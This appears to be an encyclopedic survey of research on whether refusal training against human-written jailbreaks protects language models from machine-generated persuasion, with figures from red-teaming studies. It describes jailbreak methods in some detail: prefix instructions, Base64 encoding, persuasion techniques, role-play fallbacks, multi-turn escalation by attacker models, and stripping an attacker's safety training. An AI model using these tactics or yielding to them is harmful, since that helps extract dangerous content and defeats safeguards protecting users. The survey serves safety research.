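# Does refusal training on human-written attacks protect models against machine-generated persuasion?

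## Refusal training, human-written attacks and machine-generated attacks

Refusal training is the part of a language model's fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a working scam email. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text of all kinds but does little to make it refuse harmful requests, so developers then train it on prompts it should turn down. Many of these prompts are attacks, designed to elicit what the model should withhold, for example by disguising the request or arguing for it. Testers call this work red teaming and a successful attack a jailbreak. For years people wrote nearly all of the attacks, but language models now write them too, often as persuasion in ordinary language over many turns. How far training on human-written attacks protects a model against machine-written ones is disputed.

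### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest form of refusal training needs only harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal that the model learns to give. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, call this the most common approach to making models safe. Their smaller training set had 800 illegal instructions and 2,500 ordinary helpful exchanges, and their larger one had 5,000 illegal instructions and 30,000 helpful exchanges. Without the helpful exchanges, a model could do well in training by refusing everything.

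In supervised fine-tuning the model reads the prompt and predicts the target one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss for a pair is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the total down, and refusals become likely after prompts that resemble those in the set.

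The formula has no term for harm, so a model can do well on it by learning either what makes a request dangerous or just the vocabulary and sentence shapes that the annotators happened to use for dangerous requests. The difference shows only on prompts outside the training set. Researchers take some care to vary the refusals. For example, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two benign prompts for each harmful one and drew every target at random from 20 stock refusals so that the model would not learn just one phrase. But variety in the prompts is probably what matters for unfamiliar attacks.

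Most large developers add a second stage, which works from comparisons. The model produces two or more replies to an attack, and a person marks the safer one. A separate reward model r then learns to score replies so that the marked one comes out ahead, typically by lowering

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the safer reply, y⁻ the other, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies with high scores. The quantity it maximises is the average of r(x, y) minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, with β setting the strength of that brake. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model now practises on replies of its own instead of copying someone else's, and the reward can favour a refusal that explains itself over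 a curt one. The prompts, however, still come from the same stock of attacks.

Refusal training also causes over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat model, gives a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but a much higher one on 210 borderline prompts that only look dangerous, such as a request for the recipe of a sweet called Christmas Crack. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to words that occur in the harmful training prompts but also have innocent uses, such as "drop" and "execute", which are everyday commands in database programming. Training on 248 harmless prompts built around such trigger words gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than training on some 22,000 generic harmless prompts.

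So refusal can depend on vocabulary, at least in models of the size that academics train. The largest models need not depend on it much, since the AI company Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A safety figure means little without an over-refusal figure, because a model that refuses everything is immune to every attack.

### Where the human attacks came from

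The best-documented early collection of human-written attacks is Anthropic's, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest through Upwork. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The loose instructions told workers to pick a topic, note down a plan, and try to make the assistant behave badly over about four turns. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching a bad one and produced the labelled pairs that a reward model needs. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, went to a single model of 52 billion parameters to collect these pairs.

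The training had a visible effect. The RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the three other kinds of model in the study showed no such trend. But the collected attacks were a patchy sample of what attackers might do. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, and because workers were paid by the task, some reused a template to ask for insults about one group after another. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code. The researchers also found, in informal tests among themselves, that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked, but the released data contained no attacks of this kind.

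Meta was more systematic with Llama 2. Its annotators wrote prompts they thought would cause unsafe replies, then wrote safe replies themselves. Their guidelines combined risk topics with "attack vectors", which included psychological manipulation (such as a false show of authority), false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role play and languages other than English. After a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF, and it ended with roughly 100,000 safety samples and 900,000 helpfulness samples. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, also attacked successive versions of the model, sometimes in extended dialogues, and Meta used their findings in further training.

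The list of vectors shows that human-written training data contained persuasion from early on, so machine-generated arguments and appeals are not wholly unlike the attacks in that data. It is harder to tell how much persuasion the data contained, because Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a sample of attacks by the harm sought, such as hate speech or violence, and not by the method used.

One of Meta's measures also shows how closely this kind of testing was tied to human effort. It counted the prompts that drew a violating reply per person per hour, and for the smallest Llama 2 chat model the count fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. One success in a little over two hours is discouraging for a person, but it is hard to know what that rate implies for an attacker that can hold thousands of conversations in the same time.

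OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human red teaming still turns up valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs. The company has therefore trained a model, GPT‑Red, to attack its other models, and has used it and its precursors in training each production model since GPT‑5.3. The published results concern prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or a web page is meant to make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. This is a different failure from answering a harmful request. For harmful requests, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT‑6 Astra describes new robustness training, repeat tests on jailbreaks from earlier periods, human red teaming, and new rounds with automated attackers to check the improvements. OpenAI therefore no longer releases models that have faced only human attacks,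 and such models are now found mainly among older releases and in experiments.

### Attackers that are themselves models

Machine-written attacks go back to the same year as Anthropic's dataset. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an attacker model wrote questions, a target model replied, and a classifier decided whether each reply was offensive. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot steered only by a hand-written prompt. Given only a one-line instruction, the attacker produced half a million different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

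The team then raised the attacker's success rate, either by showing it earlier successes as examples or by fine-tuning it on them. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's verdict as the reward, took the rate above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions then contained the same word. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the questions more varied, and they were about as difficult and diverse as those written by paid human adversaries in an existing dataset. Fewer of the machine-generated questions were themselves offensive, at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the attacker that only followed an instruction, compared with 36% of the human questions. However, the study tested only single opening questions on a target without refusal training, so it established the method but left open how well refusal training would protect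 against it.

Machine attackers since then come in roughly three types. An instructed attacker is an ordinary model told to write or reword attacks, and it gets no feedback on the results. A revising attacker reads the target's reply and tries again. PAIR, one of the automated methods that *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveys, works this way. A trained attacker has undergone reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attacks. The types can overlap. For example, GPT‑Red revises its prompts after each reply, and it was trained by reinforcement learning against defender models that were being trained at the same time.

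Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it in essentially this form:

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N attacks, yᵢ is the target model's output for that attack, and c is 1 if a judge counts the output as the harmful behaviour and 0 otherwise. The judge is often a language model.

The first is the unit of counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies report attack success rate (ASR) as the share of harmful goals the attacker achieved, however many attempts that took, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. If an attacker makes twenty attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds twice on five of them and never on the other five, the ASR is 5% by attempts and 50% by goals.

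The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common evaluators on the same 520 responses from one Llama 3 model. The ASR was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another, compared with 5.0% with a human annotator.

### Four kinds of shift

Switching from human to machine attackers is a distribution shift, meaning the attacks used later differ from those used in training. But at least four separate things can change, and experiments often change several at once.

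Wording is the most superficial difference between attacks, since the request and the approach stay the same. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote each of 440 unsafe instructions, covering 44 topics, in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, questions instead of commands, translation and ciphers. The rewriting notably changed how often the more than 50 models they tested refused. However, some variants add a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to logic, so they change more than the wording.

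Attacks differ in tactic, the means by which they are supposed to work. An attacker may ask outright, wrap the request in a story, or build a case for it over several turns. Wang and colleagues trained models on plain illegal instructions and tested them on four other tactics, including persuasion. The models held up well against plain instructions and poorly against the rest. This result doesn't compare human and machine authors, and a person who argued in the same way would presumably have got through too.

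An adaptive machine attacker adjusts its messages to the target model's replies. There is therefore no fixed set of machine attacks to train against, because the attacks change when the target is retrained. People adapt too. The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study read each reply before writing their next message. Machines differ from people more in their persistence, and in that they may be able to reuse what worked in one conversation in thousands of others.

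Finally, machine-generated attacks can be repeated with almost no effort, and even a small chance that the model fails to refuse any given attempt adds up over many repetitions.

Suppose a study compares a fixed list of human-written prompts, each tried once, with a model that can revise its attack up to fifty times, and the model succeeds far more often. Any of the four shifts could be the reason, and they call for different remedies. For example, more varied phrasing in the training data might address the first shift but not the last.

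### The risk gap

A little notation keeps these apart. Let P be the distribution of human attacks and Q the distribution of machine attacks. For either one, call it D, the risk R(D) is the expected rate of harmful compliance:

R(D) = E[h(x, y)], with the attack x drawn from D and the reply y from the model

where h is 1 if the reply gives the harmful output and 0 if it does not. The gap is then R(Q) − R(P). In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, an ASR is an estimate of such a probability, and the probability has no definite meaning until one has stated what counts as success, which harmful goals are in play, and under what conditions the attacker works. For the gap to say anything about human and machine authorship, those have to be the same on both sides.

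Suppose a model fails against 2% of plain requests, 4% of role-play attacks and 40% of multi-turn persuasion attempts. If human attackers mostly use plain requests or role play, and machine attackers mostly use persuasion, the model will fail more often against machine attackers.

| Tactic | Failure rate | Share of human attacks | Adds to R(P) | Share of machine attacks | Adds to R(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
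| Plain request | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Role play | 4% | 35% | 1.4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Multi-turn persuasion | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 60% | 24.0% |
| Total | | | 4.6% | | 25.2% |

The two columns differ by 20.6 percentage points, although both show results for the same model. The model fails against persuasion equally often whether a human or a machine writes the attack. Persuasion made up so little of the human test that the test did not reveal this weakness.

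Machines might also persuade better than people do. If the failure rate against machine-written persuasion were 50% while the human rate stayed at 40%, R(Q) would rise to 31.2%. In general, with p and q for the shares of a tactic in the human and machine mixes, and f for the model's failure rate against it,

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ (q − p) × f(human) + Σ q × (f(machine) − f(human))

with both sums running over the tactics. The first sum is the effect of the mix, here 20.6 points. The second is the effect of skill within a tactic, here 6 points. A bare comparison of two success rates gives only their total, and much of the disagreement over machine attacks comes down to which of the two is large.

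In the same example, if new training cut the failure rate against persuasion from 40% to 4% for both kinds of author, R(Q) would drop from 25.2% to 3.6%, while R(P) would fall only from 4.6% to 2.8%. A developer who tested only on the human mix would see a modest gain and might well doubt that the training was worth the trouble. A small gap is not necessarily a good result either, since a model that fails 40% of the time against every kind of attack has a gap of zero, and so does one that refuses every request.

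What decides whether the failure rate on an unfamiliar tactic is 4% or 40%? Wang and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training attacks + d + λ

The term λ is a remainder that depends on the kind of model, and d is the distance between the two sets of attacks in the model's internal representations, which training can change. Two attacks with very different wording may be close together there if the model encodes that both have the same harmful goal, and refusals learned on one should then carry over to the other. If the model encodes mainly surface features, d is large and the inequality guarantees nothing. A large d still does not predict failure, because the inequality sets only an upper limit.

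There are three views on whether refusal training on human-written attacks protects models against machine-generated persuasion. On the first, it fails because the model learns only to recognise attacks like those in its training set. On the second, well-trained refusals carry over because a capable model learns to recognise a harmful aim however the request is worded. On the third, developers can close the gap in protection by training on machine-generated attacks too, and will have to keep doing so as the attackers improve.

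## The case that refusal training fails against machine persuasion

On the pessimistic view, any collection of human-written attacks is limited and lopsided, as Anthropic's 2022 collection was, and a model trained on it learns to refuse only the kinds of attack people thought to try. An attacker model can keep producing new arguments using very little compute, in fluent prose that looks much like the ordinary requests a model is supposed to answer. Improvements in reasoning and conversation should also make each new model a better attacker, so a defence learned from human examples would fall further behind with each generation.

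Experiments clearly show that machine persuasion has worked on models with refusal training, sometimes for nearly every harmful goal that researchers tried. There is much weaker evidence that it worked because the training attacks were written by people.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The argument goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why tricks that users were sharing online still worked on models with extensive safety training.

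Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attack can set these objectives against each other. For example, a user can make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows that instruction because it is harmless in itself. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the model's training text, so the most likely continuation is now the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. RLHF penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier version, so some of the earlier tendency to comply remains by design, and more data or a larger model would not remove it.

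The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that no refusal example covers. The clearest case was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in this encoding and complied with 34% of them, presumably because its refusal data included no encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, which kept it safe. On this account, a more capable model has more abilities that refusal training can miss, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

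To test the idea, the researchers ran 30 attack methods against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests came from the developers' own red teaming, half of them adapted from Anthropic's collection, so they were close to what the developers had trained against. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. The best combinations of attacks raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and at least one attack worked on each model for every request. The three best attacks did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks.

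Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless request framed as role play. But other kinds of attack still worked, as one would expect if the training had taught the model about role play and little else.

Persuasion fits both causes of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. An appeal to research or education makes refusal look unhelpful, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists such framings under competing objectives. An argument unlike any in the refusal data would be a case of mismatched generalization. The same paper hypothesizes that attacks which fail separately can succeed together because the combination lies further from the training data. A long persuasive conversation usually combines several such attacks.

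But Wei and colleagues tested hardly any persuasion. Most of their attacks were formatting tricks devised by people, although GPT-4 helped with two of them, and the researchers predicted an arms race in which models would generate attacks on their own safety training. Such tricks have since become much less effective. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers and a role-play template, in about 47,000 attempts on each of two Anthropic models. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Developers can evidently close such gaps once they know about them. A pessimist has to reply that persuasion is different because it has no fixed format. A developer can generate thousands of encoded requests to train on, but has no comparable way to generate every argument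 that someone might make.

### Forty techniques from social science

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test of machine persuasion in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The techniques ranged from logical appeals and expert endorsement to compliments, time pressure and threats. Because ordinary models often refused to rewrite harmful requests using these techniques, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain harmful request with whichever technique they named. The fine-tuning took only 120 examples, all rewrites of the same request, and the model could still apply the techniques to other requests.

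In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 received 33,600 of these rewritten prompts, covering 42 requests in 14 categories of harm. It blocked the plain requests, but persuasive versions succeeded in every category. Logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the most effective, succeeding on over 60% of prompts in some categories, while threats did poorly.

For the second experiment, the team retrained the rewriter on 230 successful prompts and tested it on 50 harmful goals against five models. Each trial went through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4 as judge gave a reply the top harm score. Within three trials (up to 120 prompts per goal), the attack achieved 68% of the goals against the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 86% against GPT-3.5 and 88% against GPT-4. Within ten trials (up to 400 prompts per goal), it achieved between 92% and 94% against each of these models.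 It achieved none of the goals against Claude 1 or Claude 2 within three trials.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 complied earlier than GPT-3.5, and suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. They also guessed that the Claude models resisted because Anthropic had trained them partly on feedback from an AI system, while other developers relied on human feedback. The study did not test either explanation.

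It did test defences, all of which are applied when the model is in use and don't change its training. The table gives the share of the 50 goals that the attack still achieved within ten trials, and GPT-4's score out of ten on MT-bench, a general test of helpfulness.

| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase each prompt first | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
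| Tell the model to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Reduce each prompt to its core request | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The last row is probably the study's best evidence for the pessimistic view. A summariser, a second model trained for this task, removed the argument and passed only the bare request to the target, which nearly always refused it. So the targets had learned to refuse these requests, but the refusal did not carry over to the same requests with an argument around them. The summariser also cut down harmless prompts, which made the targets much less helpful.

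Later work suggests that the attacker needs no special training. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) had an uncensored model rewrite 520 harmful requests according to seven well-known principles of influence, such as scarcity and social proof. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 27.7% for Llama 2, from 0.8% to 29.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 19.4% to 71.7% for Vicuna, an open model with little safety training. Each request got seven attempts when rewritten but only one in its original form, so persuasion cannot account for the whole increase.

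Franco repeated the one-shot form of Zeng and colleagues' attack on newer models than those in either study, making one attempt at each of 7,826 harmful goals and counting a success only when four of five judge models agreed. The attack worked in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. For the subcategory of requests for help with psychological manipulation, the rate on Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. One attempt is a much milder test than 400, so the low overall rates do not mean that persuasion has become almost ineffective since 2024. They do show that a model can resist single persuasive prompts very well and that its successor can be worse at it.

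Franco had switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, so the comparison cannot show whether Fable 5.1 is a weaker defender or faced a stronger attacker.

### Reasoning models as persuaders

Zeng and colleagues' attacker wrote one message at a time and never saw the reply. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver removed that limit in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, which has become the standard citation for the pessimistic view. The study came out as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. The headline figures are the same in both versions, but the journal version adds a second control experiment, a test of a defence and a comparison of the judges with human raters.

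The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before they answer. Each received a harmful goal and general guidance on persuasion, planning over several turns and what to do after a refusal. It then talked to a target model for ten turns with no further human help. The target could see the attacker's messages but not its goal. Each attacker tried 70 goals on each of nine targets, which made 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. The goals were split evenly among seven categories, such as cybercrime, poison and self-harm.

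Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5 and were instructed to give a 5 only for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Their scores agreed well overall, but less well on the exact category. The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges' average (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers could not check whether all the harmful instructions would work.

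The attack success rate of 97.14% is the share of goals achieved at least once, or 68 of 70. A goal counted as achieved if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any point in the ten turns, so each goal had 36 conversations in which to succeed. We would expect the same rate if each conversation had an independent chance of success of only about 9%. By category, between 2.31% and 7.89% of individual replies earned the top score.

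The results for single models are more informative. In the table, a goal counts for an attacker if that attacker achieved it against at least one of the nine targets, and for a target if at least one of the four attackers achieved it against that target. The percentages are from Hagendorff and colleagues, and the intervals are from their preprint.

| Role | Model | Goals achieved, of 70 | Share | 95% interval |
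|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90.00% | 81–95% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% | 77–93% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% | 7–23% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.00% | 81–95% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% | 50–72% |
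| Target | o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% | 24–46% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% | 23–45% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% | 1–10% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave way on only two goals and DeepSeek-V3 on 63, so anyone who claims that refusal training simply fails against machine persuasion has to explain the difference. The attacking models varied nearly as much. Qwen3 235B tended to reveal its tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and began defending against the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

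When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the highest rate of top scores was about 4%, for DeepSeek-V3, so the targets refused nearly all of them. But each direct request had only one chance to succeed, while the conversations had many. In a second control that kept the same guidance and the same ten turns, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, took over as attacker on a random subset of the goals. Only 4 of 900 replies earned the top score, so persistence over ten turns was not enough, and the attacker's skill mattered a great deal.

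The attackers' arguments were not especially new. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in about 85% of their messages, an educational or research framing in 69% and a hypothetical scenario in 66%. These largely matched the strategies in the guidance, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond it. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. This weakens the claim that models defeat refusal training by finding arguments that humans don't use, because people supplied most of the strategies here and the models added persistence, fluency and timing.

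The test of a defence supports the same conclusion. The researchers attached a fixed reminder to each message to the target, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought or escalated towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the goals, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top score, and the average of each conversation's highest score fell from 4.0 to 2.6. Apparently the targets could often recognise the attack once prompted to look for it. The study did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would spoil.

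*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning specifically in multi-turn persuasion had an average success rate of 87.3% across four target models.

### Do stronger models erode the safeguards of others?

Hagendorff and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, which they call alignment regression. As models get better at reasoning and strategy, they also get better at undermining the safety training of other models, so progress in capability may weaken the safeguards of every model released earlier, which would make the problem permanent.

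Their data support it only loosely. They compared four attackers from roughly the same period and one non-reasoning model, and one of the four, the large reasoning model Qwen3 235B, was a poor attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test. It covers more than 600 pairings of attacker and target and four types of machine attack, two of them based on persuasion or gradual escalation. The researchers first removed the attackers' own safety training, using fewer than 1,500 harmful examples, so that refusals by the attackers would not confuse the results. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do something similar.

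Stronger models are better attackers, as the pessimists say. Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. Scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, as one would expect if the attacks worked by persuasion.

But stronger targets were also harder to break. For any given target, the researchers found that success depended on the attacker's lead, roughly as

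log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a + b × δ

where ASR is the share of 50 harmful goals achieved, with up to 25 attempts at each, δ is the attacker's lead over the target on the benchmark (negative if the target is ahead), and a and b are numbers fitted to that target. Take a target with a = 0 and b = 1. An evenly matched attacker achieves 50% of the goals, one with a lead of 2 achieves 88%, and one that trails by 2 achieves 12%.

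If this holds, each new model mainly threatens weaker models that are still in use, and alignment regression describes a real danger to them. The newest targets also benefit from greater capability, so safeguards in general are not necessarily getting weaker. This is also hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are easier to persuade, which rested largely on a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues say suggests that heavy safety tuning can protect a model against stronger attackers for longer.

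The curve does support the pessimists indirectly. A person's ability is more or less fixed, so human testers should find fewer failures as models improve, as Panfilov and colleagues forecast. They would then supply fewer successful attacks to train on, and the human-written part of the training data could become less useful just as machine attackers become more dangerous.

### What had the targets learned?

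The main objection to all this evidence is that none of the studies controls what the target models were trained on. The studies measure how often machine attacks succeed against finished models. The pessimistic view is that these attacks succeed because refusals learned from human-written attacks do not transfer to machine persuasion, and supporting that claim requires knowing which attacks were in the training set.

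DeepSeek-V3 might have given way on 63 goals because its developer did little safety training on anything but plain harmful requests. Claude 4 Sonnet might have resisted because Anthropic had trained it on machine-generated conversations, or because refusal training on human-written attacks transferred very well. The results fit all three explanations, which have opposite implications for the dispute.

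None of the studies had human persuaders pursue the same goals with the same number of attempts, so they estimate R(Q), the risk from machine attacks, without a matching estimate of R(P), the risk from human ones. A patient person with the same guidance and 400 tries might have done just as well as Zeng and colleagues' rewriter. In that case, the problem would be persuasion in general, or the number of tries, rather than machine authorship.

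Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm the two causes they proposed only indirectly, because the models were proprietary. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their target models the same safety training, but decided that it would cost too much and would not resemble real deployments.

Llama 2 comes closest to an exception, since Meta's human-written attacks included some persuasion. That was clearly not enough, because Zeng and colleagues' rewriter still achieved 92% of the goals against the smallest chat model. But Meta did not report how much persuasion the attacks included, so the failure could as easily be due to too few examples as to a limit on what human examples can teach. Anthropic's Claude 2, by contrast, resisted every machine-written persuasive prompt, with up to 120 tried for each of 50 goals. Anthropic had a large collection of human-written attacks,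 but we don't know what else it trained Claude 2 on, so Claude 2 is about as good evidence for successful transfer as Llama 2 is against it.

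## The case that well-trained refusals carry over

The optimistic view is that refusals carry over because an attacker gains nothing unless the model writes the harmful output, even if most of the message is flattery, invented credentials or moral argument. A model that has learned which outputs are harmful can therefore decline however good the argument is, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Each generation of language models is also better at recognizing the purpose of a long and devious message, so progress should help the defender at least as much as the attacker.

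The argument that refusals carry over is most convincing for outputs that no context could make acceptable, such as instructions for a nerve agent, and less convincing where the right answer depends on who is asking. A pharmacist may have a good reason to ask about lethal doses, and a model that ignored all reasons would refuse many people it should help. But a model that accepts good reasons can sometimes be deceived by false ones.

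The optimistic view could still be right even though attacks often succeed against some models, because those models may have had thin or outdated refusal training. Its supporters can point to Claude 4 Sonnet, which complied with only 2.86% of the goals when Hagendorff and colleagues' reasoning models attacked it. If they are right, a target's training should matter much more than its size, and attacks should succeed mostly where people could disagree about whether the output is harmful. Refusals learned from a few kinds of attack should also hold against kinds that were absent from the training.

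### Essays against the evidence

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had three leading models try to talk one another into writing essays that contradict settled science or history. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B. Each model played attacker against all three, including a copy of itself, which made nine pairings. Each pairing had ten five-turn conversations on each of six topics, for a total of 540.

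The attacker received a false claim to defend and a rough plan, which was to ask for an essay with a clear thesis, bring a new argument each turn, and finish by requesting a final version. If the target refused in the first two or three turns, the attacker was to ask for the same essay in the voice of a fictional character who believed the claim. The attacker wrote every message itself, and none of the three models had special training as an attacker. Qwen3.5 397B also served as the judge. It counted a conversation as a success if the target wrote a persuasive essay for the false claim at any of the five turns, even with a disclaimer or a later retraction.

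The table gives the number of successful conversations, out of 30 for each target and topic.

| Topic | Grok 4.20 as target | Qwen3.5 397B as target | Claude Opus 4.7 as target | All targets, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creationism | 6 | 17 | 30 | 53 |
| Flat earth | 7 | 18 | 24 | 49 |
| Climate change denial | 1 | 8 | 22 | 31 |
| Racial differences in innate intelligence | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
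| Holocaust denial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 11% | 24% | 51% | 29% |

Nogueira and colleagues are themselves pessimistic. They argue that a single direct request does not adequately test a refusal, and that tests with weak attackers understate a model's vulnerability. The choice of attacker did matter. Opus succeeded in 41% of its conversations, Qwen3.5 in 34% and Grok in 12%. Opus succeeded in 65% of conversations against a copy of itself, which may be an underestimate because an output limit cut off some of its messages mid-sentence.

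The differences between topics are roughly what we would expect if well-trained refusals carry over. The attackers got only one essay denying the Holocaust in 90 conversations. This is partly because some attackers refused to attack, but Grok and Opus, which usually did make the request, got none in 60. (A true success rate of up to about 5% could still produce no successes in 60 conversations.) Requests to argue for creationism are different, because people defend positions they reject in debating clubs and school assignments, and a developer could reasonably want a model to help them.

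Opus seems to have treated some of the requests this way. In its essays on climate change, it repeatedly included a note saying that the text was one-sided, and it kept the note even when the attacker asked three or four times to remove it. Nogueira and colleagues accept that whether the safeguard worked here depends on which harm one is worried about. They also acknowledge that a stricter judge would lower the rates for creationism, flat earth and climate change the most, because those essays often use disclaimers and fictional framing.

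This defence is limited, because Opus also wrote essays against vaccines in 8 of 30 conversations and essays claiming innate racial differences in intelligence in another 8, and few people would call those harmless. Opus was the least resistant of the three targets, although Claude 4 Sonnet, from the same company, was much more resistant. Perhaps Anthropic's training covers instructions for cybercrime or poisoning much better than it covers misleading essays. If so, good results on one kind of harm are weak evidence about another, and an optimist should claim only that refusals carry over to new arguments for the same kind of harmful output.

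Some successes were also not due to persuasion. As a target, Opus produced an essay in 51% of conversations, but in 17% it did so in its first reply, when the attacker had done little more than state a position and ask. It gave way later in about 34%. Across all targets, the share of conversations with an essay was 6% after one turn, 22% after two, 26% after three and 29% after five. More than half of the successes therefore came on the second turn, and argument after the third added only three percentage points.

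As an attacker, Opus also used arguments that its instructions did not mention. It claimed that other AI systems comply with such requests and that a refusal prevents readers from evaluating the case for themselves. Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that a strong attacker applies more pressure than its operator planned, but it is unclear how much these arguments helped. Their example of the second argument comes from a conversation with Qwen3.5 about race and intelligence, a topic on which Opus got no essay from that model in any of ten conversations.

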